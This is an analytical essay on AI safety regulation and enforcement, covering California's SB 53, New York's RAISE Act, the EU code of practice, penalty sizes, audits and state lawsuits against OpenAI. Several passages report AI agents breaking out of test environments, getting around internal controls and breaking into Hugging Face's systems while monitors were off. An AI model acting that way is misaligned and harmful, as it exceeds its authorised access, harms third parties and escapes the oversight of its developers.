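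*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to extend the law to models in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. That definition covers the attack on Hugging Face but not the earlier break-ins at OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

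### The European code of practice

The EU AI Act gives every company with a systemic-risk model the same basic duties, whatever its revenue. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the company can try to show that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable or widely used enough. Releasing a model openly exempts a developer from some of the paperwork for ordinary models, but not from the systemic-risk duties.

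The code of practice of July 2025 explains how to fulfil these duties. Companies that sign it can use it to show the Commission that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, as did the smaller developers Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it still has to obey the Act.

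The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code, and almost 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners took part. The experts also held separate workshops with model developers, because the developers would have to follow the code. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the developers privileged access. The third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks every signatory had to assess to an optional list. This change benefited the companies, but that doesn't prove their lobbying caused it.

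The Act calls for simpler ways for small firms to comply, and the code lets small and medium-sized signatories ask the Commission's AI Office for help evaluating their models. A firm that adapts another company's model normally takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original.

The Commission could not fine model developers during the first year of the new rules, and it offered them help with complying. It has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, although they have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly delayed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, and did not change the date from which it could fine model developers.

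### Companies still write much of the standard

In SB 53's findings, California's legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The law's central duty therefore required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, without setting how strict it had to be. New York's legislators repeated California's finding almost word for word.

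A large developer that fails to follow its own framework now breaks the law. The law does much less about weak promises, since a company can set its danger threshold very high and still comply.

Both laws allow a large developer to loosen its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Neither law requires the justification to be a good one. xAI would now have to explain a change like its removal of the capability thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded.

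*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be obsolete, and the companies have much of the expertise. SB 53 therefore lets them design their own precautions while the government checks their claims and gathers evidence for later laws. This was a reasonable way to begin, but the checking is thin because SB 53 gives officials reports and summaries but no right to inspect a lab. One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, now works at OpenAI.

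In September 2026 California added two laws on outside auditors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes California as the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia. SB 813 lets the state approve independent bodies to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, and California still sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. Under SB 813 as enacted, which is less generous to developers than the original bill, an audit is relevant to a company's liability but doesn't settle it.

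The European Act goes further, because it requires a company to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not its framework promises to. A lab could follow a weak framework and still break European law. But the code lets each signatory define its own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, so how strict the Act is in practice depends largely on how often the Commission rejects those decisions.

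Lobbying also helped weaken the American laws. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. They also dropped a requirement that developers publish assessments of models they use internally. Developers now submit those assessments to the state in confidence. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

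In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews describes similar pressure in New York. The bill legislators passed included penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. It would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits that ban, which was the closest either state came to setting a standard of its own.

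### How much the penalties would hurt

A $1 million fine is 0.002% of annual revenue for a lab that earns $50 billion a year, or about ten minutes of sales. For a company just over the $500 million threshold, it is 0.2% of revenue, or about 17.5 hours of sales. Relative to revenue, the fine is about a hundred times larger for the smaller company, but it is still small.

| Annual revenue (dollars for the American laws, euros for the EU) | California, one violation | New York, one repeat violation | EU maximum |
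|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 0.002% | 0.006% | 3% (1.5 billion) |
| Just over 500 million | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3% (15 million) |
| 50 million | No fine | No fine | 30% (15 million) |

The European cap on fines rises with revenue, so a large lab can't treat it as a trivial expense. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to fine a lab $1.5 billion. But the European maximum never falls below €15 million, which makes it harshest, relative to revenue, for the smallest companies. For other fines under the Act, small businesses face the lower of the fixed and revenue-based limits instead of the higher, but that relief doesn't cover fines on developers of general-purpose models.

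The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so it is very unlikely to fine a start-up 30% of its revenue for a late document. Large companies rarely pay the maximum either. The EU's data-protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. In 2023, the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest fine under that law at the time, which was about 1% of Meta's revenue.

The American fines are too small to outweigh the cost of a serious precaution. The lab in the negligence example could spend $20 million on extra testing. If the lab skipped testing that its framework had promised, California could fine it $1 million under SB 53, leaving it $19 million better off. With a possible fine of €1.5 billion, even a 2% chance of paying the maximum would cost the lab more on average than the testing. SB 53 may still influence a lab through embarrassment or by providing evidence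 for other lawsuits.

### Three developers compared

Three invented companies show how unevenly the rules apply. The first is a leading lab with $50 billion of revenue. The second is a mid-sized developer with $300 million, which keeps its models private and has trained one with just over 10^26 operations. The third earns $50 million and has released an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. In this example, a full programme of testing and paperwork would cost any of them $5 million a year.

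| | Leading lab | Mid-sized closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say in the standard | Writes frameworks that others copy, and negotiates with officials | Can comment on drafts, but has few staff to write them | Can comment, but may find that the draft assumes a closed model |
| Cost of a $5 million programme | 0.01% of revenue | 1.7% of revenue | 10% of revenue |
| Legal duties | All the heavier duties in all three places | Lighter duties and no fines in the two states, but all the systemic-risk duties in the EU | None under the two state laws, but all the systemic-risk duties in the EU |
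| Public scrutiny | Constant, from journalists, senators and rating groups | Occasional, and outsiders see only what it releases | Little press attention, but anyone can test the model |
| Paying for $1 billion of harm | 2% of a year's revenue | More than three years' revenue | 20 years' revenue |

California and the EU treat small developers differently. California's findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the state exempts those companies from most duties. The EU keeps the duties but helps small developers meet them. A small developer with a powerful model therefore has much more to do under the EU's rules than under California's, even though it had little influence on either.

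The leading lab has the most duties, can bear them most easily, and had the most influence over what they are. It can often get a requirement changed if it objects, and if it fails, it pays 0.01% of its revenue.

The last row supports covering small companies. A company that can't pay for a disaster has less to fear from a lawsuit, so liability does less to make it careful. Without insurance or some kind of inspection, the victims would bear most of the loss.

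Disclosure rules also affect who can scrutinise a company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that SB 53's reports on new models are public, while comparable disclosures under the EU AI Act go to regulators. Public reports are more useful to a small rival, which can learn from them about a leading lab's methods without belonging to its industry forum.

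### Whether the rules entrench the leaders

Smaller developers have long suspected that the leading labs want rules only they can afford. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made a version of this charge when he called the labs' planned standards body a cartel. In 2023, Mistral argued that the EU should regulate AI products by their uses and leave the underlying models unregulated. In July 2025, its chief executive joined dozens of other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act.

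The economic argument is that a risk assessment takes roughly as much work whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so this fixed cost is hardest to bear for the company with the fewest sales. Investors may then decide that the smaller company isn't worth backing, and the leading labs lose a competitor without having to improve their own products.

Europe's data-protection law provides some evidence that regulation can hurt small companies more than large ones. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that in the week after the law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside suppliers of tools such as advertising and analytics, and the market for these tools became 17% more concentrated. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, above all Google, and drop the small ones. But that law applied to companies of every size, whereas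 SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt the smaller companies that regulation is supposed to hurt.

Evidence about the cost of AI laws themselves is scarce. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year maintaining it. The higher set-up figure is 0.7% of revenue for a company earning €50 million. These forecasts were made before the EU AI Act became law, and they concern products such as recruitment software. Testing whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon would cost much more.

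The American laws probably add little to the leading labs' costs, since these labs were already publishing frameworks. Under SB 53, an existing model card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information. A company that crosses the $500 million threshold has to start from nothing, but it can copy from many published frameworks. For a company that has spent $140 million training a model, even a $5 million compliance programme would add less than 4% to that cost.

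New York's RAISE Act makes large developers pay the regulator's costs in "pro rata shares" but doesn't define the term, so the fee could favour the largest companies, depending on how the state divides it. If the office costs $10 million a year and ten companies split that equally, each would pay $1 million. That is 0.002% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 0.2% for one earning just over $500 million. A fee based on revenue would take the same percentage from both.

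OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI also opposed SB 53. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the entrenchment argument, which is that heavy regulation helps the large labs. The argument is more convincing when it concerns who writes the details. Large developers must explain how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices", so a growing company that had no part in that consensus will have to measure itself against its rivals' practices. Insurers and big customers may ask for the same practices from companies that the law exempts.

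Exempting small firms from rules can also hurt those firms. In 2023 the French, German and Italian governments considered a proposal to bind only the major developers, most of them American. They argued that the rules should bind everyone, because an exemption that seemed to favor smaller European companies could reduce trust in them and lose them customers. Mistral and Cohere may have reasoned similarly when they signed the European code despite their misgivings.

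### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some scholars think lawmakers should decide which developers to regulate based on a company's resources instead of the number of operations used to train a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies above a threshold such as $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. They pointed out that many dangers come from the company as a whole, including poor security and risky internal use of unreleased models.

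Company-based rules would have suited the Hugging Face incident well. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, so rules about releasing a particular model could have done little, but a duty to run the company's tests safely could have helped. Company-based rules are also harder to avoid by making a dangerous model slightly smaller.

Duties that differ by developer size would also match influence more closely, and it is fair to ask more of companies whose practices others copy. Banking regulators similarly impose extra capital requirements on the largest banks because a large bank's failure would hurt everyone else.

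Banking also shows the danger of setting a size threshold too high. In 2018 Congress raised from $50 billion to $250 billion the assets at which American banks automatically faced the strictest rules. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the government protected all its depositors because it feared panic at other banks. The Federal Reserve later concluded that its lighter approach to banks of that size had made supervision less effective.

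A small AI developer could also do disproportionate harm, especially with an open-weight model. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. DeepSeek-V3 became one of the strongest open-weight models of its time with about a thirtieth of the computing power at which the American laws begin to apply. California's SB 53 states in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

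The best arrangement would therefore combine the two approaches. Company-level duties, such as secure testing, protection for whistleblowers and help with writing better standards, should grow with the developer's resources. A minimum standard for releasing a dangerous model should apply to everyone, because the harm to victims doesn't depend on the developer's revenue. Governments can make that minimum affordable by paying for shared tests or computing power. SB 53 planned something similar, a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but made the work depend on later funding.

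In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom cited AI agents that had defeated their makers' security measures and ordered work on tougher rules. The resulting proposals, published on 18 November, recommend that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also make independent testing compulsory and let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

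Two bills based on these recommendations followed on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, explains that AB 1 would toughen SB 53, place evaluators inside the labs and lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as Europe's. SB 27 would cap the share of its computing power a lab could use for AI research, and require minimum spending on safety and security.

Mowshowitz expects critics to call the bills regulatory capture, because their main restrictions apply only to frontier labs. He replies that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That seems right for SB 27's research limit, which takes more computing power from a large lab than from a small one. It is less certain for AB 1, because its lower threshold would also cover developers that had no part in writing the frameworks SB 53 was based on.

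## Enforcing public promises

California's AB 1 and SB 27 are still only bills, and most of the labs' shared safety standards are voluntary promises. A promise to the public is not normally a contract, because nobody has given the lab anything in return. People can't sue a lab simply for breaking such a promise.

A lab can make a promise binding by putting it in a contract. A hospital or government department that buys an AI service could insist on outside testing. A supplier that knowingly makes false claims to get paid by the US government can owe three times the government's loss. Regulators can also bargain for promises. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico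 report, the agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Statutes such as SB 53 bind large developers to the frameworks they publish.

Most other promises are enforceable only through laws against misleading customers and investors. A lab that is honest about its weak precautions doesn't break these laws.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has used the same test for deception since 1983. It must show three things:

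- The company said something, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead customers.
- Customers who understood it that way were being reasonable.
- The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect their choices about the product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone suffered harm. A company must also have good evidence for any factual claim about its product before making the claim. Most states have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce.

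The FTC has applied this test to a promise about a company's internal controls. In 2014, after reports that Uber's staff had looked up passengers' journeys, Uber said it closely monitored access to passengers' data. According to the FTC, Uber built an automated monitoring system but stopped using it less than a year later. Uber settled in 2017 and accepted regular outside audits for 20 years. A lab that claimed to watch its agents during tests but left its monitors off would be in much the same position.

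The wording of a promise makes a great difference, as four invented statements illustrate.

| Statement | What would make it deceptive | How hard that is to prove |
|---|---|---|
| "We monitor every agent during tests" | The lab wasn't monitoring some of them | Fairly easy with the lab's records |
| "Our chatbot is safe for teenagers" | The lab had no good evidence for the claim | Harder, because experts may disagree about what "safe" means |
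| "We will pause if a model crosses this threshold" | The lab didn't intend to pause when it made or repeated the promise | Hard without internal messages |
| "We care deeply about safety" | Almost nothing | Nearly impossible, because courts treat such statements as "puffery" that nobody relies on |

A broken promise about the future isn't automatically deceptive, since the company may have meant it at the time. If the company has reserved the right to revise the promise, it can announce a weaker policy before acting on it and will have told the truth throughout. Anthropic did roughly this in February 2026, when it weakened its promise to pause and published its reasons. Deception law is more useful against a lab that changes its practice but leaves the old promise on its website.

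The law puts some limits on revising a promise. Gateway Learning, which sold children's reading kits, told customers that it wouldn't share their personal information without consent. It then rented the information out and rewrote its policy to allow this, even for data it had already collected. The FTC called the retroactive change unfair, and the company settled in 2004. Few people give a lab anything because of its safety framework, but a business that signed a long contract because of a particular pledge could make a similar complaint if the lab later revised it.

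Materiality may also be a problem, because someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care how its developer isolates experimental models. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but a company can try to prove otherwise. This would be harder if its customers included banks, which have good reason to worry about a supplier whose agents break into other companies' computers.

Labs may also argue that their safety frameworks are contributions to public debate, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike tried this defence when an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it over its statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the Supreme Court of California held that the statements were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. Nike later settled for $1.5 million. The court's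 reasoning seems to apply to a lab's description of its own tests, but not to an executive's forecast about the dangers of AI.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company violates it. Facebook, for example, accepted a privacy order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. State attorneys general can often seek penalties without a prior order.

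### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share outside lawyers and long identical passages. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, about products that were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and delusions, helping people plan violence, and giving dangerous medical advice.

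The states also say that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). This claim should easily meet the materiality test, since parents care whether a company has tested a product their children use. The states still have to identify what OpenAI said about its testing and show that it was misleading.

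Some of the other charges concern the company's wider promises. Bernard and Hendrix list several things the states call a façade of safety, including OpenAI's non-profit status, which it has largely abandoned, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. This is probably the July 2023 pledge, in which OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, but the four years don't end until July 2027, so it could argue that it hasn't broken the promise yet. The states would have a better case if they found that OpenAI still advertised the pledge after deciding not to keep it.

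In a statement reproduced in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". The Associated Press noted that all the allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states replied that it was far from clear that the current version was any less dangerous.

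Later improvements can't make an earlier claim true, though they may persuade a judge that a court order against OpenAI is no longer needed. Being singled out isn't a defence to deception either, because each company is responsible for its own statements.

The states want much more than corrected advertising. They ask for changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, and some ask the courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Arkansas wants a pause on advanced model testing and $10,000 per violation, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026). A judge may well doubt that a consumer protection case is the right place to decide how companies train frontier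 models.

The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If the court counted one violation for each of 100,000 misled users in Arkansas, the maximum would be $1 billion. If it counted only ten misleading statements, the maximum would be $100,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI.

Florida may get a ruling earlier. It was the first state to sue OpenAI, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The state wants to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) reports that on 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary order while the case continues. Texas has also sued OpenAI and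 Sam Altman under the state's consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

California Attorney General Bonta's November suit tests more directly whether promises about frontier safety are enforceable. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to stop a model from breaking out. It also alleges that during these experiments OpenAI deliberately left out or removed the safeguards its public products have, and didn't follow its own internal policies.

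These are mostly factual claims, like Uber's claim about monitoring. OpenAI has admitted that its monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but Bonta still has to show that OpenAI's public assurances covered those tests, or that ordinary readers would have thought they did. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that since the incident the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. That is a better answer to the charge that OpenAI hides problems now than to the charge that it misled people before July.

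### What investors can sue over

A company that sells shares to the public must give investors a prospectus describing its business and risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the prospectus, or the registration statement it belongs to, contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they checked carefully.

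Anthropic published its prospectus in September 2026 and went public in November. According to Duball, who cites Reuters, the company warned in the prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, and that it was unclear which laws would apply to harm they caused. It also warned that its models' autonomous capabilities "could increase the potential for harm" through errors, misalignment or security exploits.

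Such warnings protect the company as well as its investors, because a buyer who has read about a risk can't easily complain if it happens. But a company can't describe something as only a possibility if it has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks hadn't materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. If Anthropic had known of a serious loss of control and written only that one "could" occur, its investors could make the same argument. But Anthropic had publicly disclosed its test escapes before the share offering, which would make such a claim harder.

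Investors' claims can be much larger than the fines in AI safety laws. Suppose a lab sells 50 million shares at $100, and they are worth $85 when investors sue over an accident that the prospectus concealed. The investors could claim $15 a share, or $750 million. If the lab proves that $5 of the fall came from a general decline in technology shares, the claim drops to $500 million.

Companies can also be penalized for misleading statements outside a prospectus. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was safe, although an internal review had found a continuing safety problem with its flight software. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, without admitting wrongdoing. Private investors usually find it harder to win a case over such statements than over a prospectus,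 because they must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

Investors aren't a good substitute for the public, though. They can recover only what they lost on their shares, and an accident that hurts many people may barely affect the share price. A lapse in AI testing is also more likely to be material at Anthropic, whose whole business is AI, than at Google or Microsoft. And a company can satisfy the law by telling investors that it may weaken its safety policy whenever competition requires.

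### Following an audit from start to finish

Regulators and investors often learn that a safety claim was false only after an accident. An outside auditor could find out earlier if the lab can't control the result. The White House accord requires each signatory to use an independent auditor or evaluator, but the accord and the December 2026 timetable leave some of the most important details undecided.

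| Step | How independence can fail | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | The lab hires a firm that helped design its controls or hopes for more work | Who qualifies, what "independent" means and how to handle conflicts of interest |
| Scope | The lab leaves out its riskiest activity | How strong the controls must be, beyond working as intended |
| Access | The lab hands over selected records | Which records, staff and unreleased models the auditor can examine |
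| Findings | The lab presses the auditor to soften a conclusion | What happens when they disagree |
| Publication | The lab releases only a favourable summary | When the audit must finish and who sees the full report |
| Correction | The lab accepts a finding but doesn't act on it | How soon the lab must fix the problem, and any penalty for not doing so |

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out the first of these gaps. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in how the signatories fill that gap. She warns that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with audits of vastly different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of business relationships before the work begins, and independent reviews of their work.

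Some of these rules would bring business to firms like hers. For example, she suggests accreditation "where appropriate", which established audit firms could probably get more easily than a research group such as METR. But she concedes that conventional auditors don't necessarily know how to test a model, nor technical experts how to audit a company's management. Her main criticism holds regardless of her commercial interest, since the word "independent" means little if each company can define it.

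Financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, made an independent board committee responsible for hiring the auditor, and set up a body to inspect audit firms. The AI companies have also promised independent board committees, but their deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the target date for a committee meeting, so managers may choose the auditor before the committee has met.

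An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Factories there hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors randomly assigned to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. AI labs could pay into a similar fund, although far fewer people can audit a frontier model than can measure factory pollution.

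A good auditor can still miss the main problem if the audit's scope is too narrow. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only one week of the Hugging Face incident, so their review excluded the warnings of May and June. Desai points out that customers may take a favourable report on a few controls as an endorsement of the whole system. An auditor's report should list what the lab left out of the audit, and the auditor should be free to publish that list even if the lab keeps technical details secret.

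Under the accord, only the lab's own staff and board follow up on findings, so a lab that ignores one doesn't have to answer to anyone outside the company. Managers would have a much stronger reason to fix serious faults if the auditor had to report any that remained unfixed after, say, 30 days to a regulator.

### How companies respond to recorded harms

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) looked for evidence that publicity is enough to make companies explain and correct their mistakes. It analysed all 962 incidents listed as of March 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, along with 4,743 related reports, mostly from the news media.

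The database's editors had tagged 163 of these reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses, a tag meant for official public statements by whoever developed or used the AI system. The researchers read the reports and found that only 5 fit that description. The rest recorded the reactions of other people, such as victims and politicians, or comments a company made when a journalist or regulator asked. Those comments often blamed a customer or supplier.

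Even in the five official responses, the companies didn't explain what they had learned or would do differently, though they said they intended to improve. The responses included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016, and Google's statement about inaccurate historical images from its Gemini model.

Companies didn't seem more likely to respond when it was clear who was responsible. The same organisation had developed and used the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Most of the tagged reports weren't company responses, however, which weakens this comparison. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that companies take harm to organisations more seriously than harm to individual users. For example, Microsoft published a blog post about Tay, but opened an investigation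 within a month when it harmed another organisation.

The sample depends on which stories English-language media covered and volunteers submitted, so it can't be used to estimate how often AI companies respond in general. Companies may also have responded in ways that nobody recorded. But the finding gives little support to the idea that embarrassment alone produces useful explanations. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published far more than these companies did, though by then it also faced attention from senators and an investigation by California's attorney general.

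### Why enforcement may lead companies to promise less

Enforcing promises has an awkward side effect, which is that companies can avoid trouble by making fewer of them. A lab that cares only about money will publish a promise if

benefit of the promise > chance of breaking it and being caught × penalty

Suppose a promise to monitor every test would bring a lab $6 million in extra business, and the lab sees a 5% chance of breaking it and being caught. With a penalty of $100 million, the expected cost is $5 million, so the lab makes the promise. If the penalty doubles, the expected cost rises to $10 million. Ideally, the lab would then monitor its tests better. If that cuts the risk to 2% and costs less than $2 million, the promise is still worth making. Otherwise the lab will say nothing or write "we may monitor tests where appropriate".

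Enforcement can also make promises more valuable, because customers have more reason to believe them. A careful lab, which is unlikely to break its promises, could then attract customers that a careless lab couldn't. This works only if customers compare promises, and few people read a safety framework before choosing a chatbot.

Something similar seems to have happened with climate targets. In 2022 the consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies and found that about a quarter of those with science-based targets for cutting emissions didn't plan to publicise them. Fear of being accused of "greenwashing" may be part of the reason, though the survey couldn't show how large a part.

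There is less evidence that lawsuits have made AI labs weaken their promises. The leading labs weakened their pause promises before the eight states sued, and none of the reasons Anthropic gave for its change concerned lawsuits. The new suits could still affect the labs' next frameworks, because company lawyers can now see attorneys general citing old pledges as evidence.

The FTC can also act without a broken promise if a practice is "unfair," meaning that it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC could use this power against the hotel company Wyndham over its poor computer security. A lab that promised nothing could face a similar case if its carelessness exposed customers' data. But unfairness law generally requires harm that has happened or is likely, so it is less useful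 for rare disasters.

A better remedy is to require a minimum promise from every leading lab. If each had to promise to run its monitors during tests, for instance, none could gain by staying silent, and a lab could reduce its expected penalty only by keeping the promise. The requirement must cover what labs do as well as what they disclose. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect personal data to post a privacy policy and follow it, but a website could comply by announcing that it shared nearly everything. SB 53's rule on frameworks has the same weakness.

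If labs feared being punished for breaking additional promises, they might promise no more than the legal minimum. To avoid this, legislators could reserve the heaviest penalties for breaches of the minimum and let labs withdraw additional promises after, say, 90 days' public notice with reasons. The old promise would still cover any model whose training had already begun, so a lab couldn't drop a threshold just because its newest model was about to cross it.
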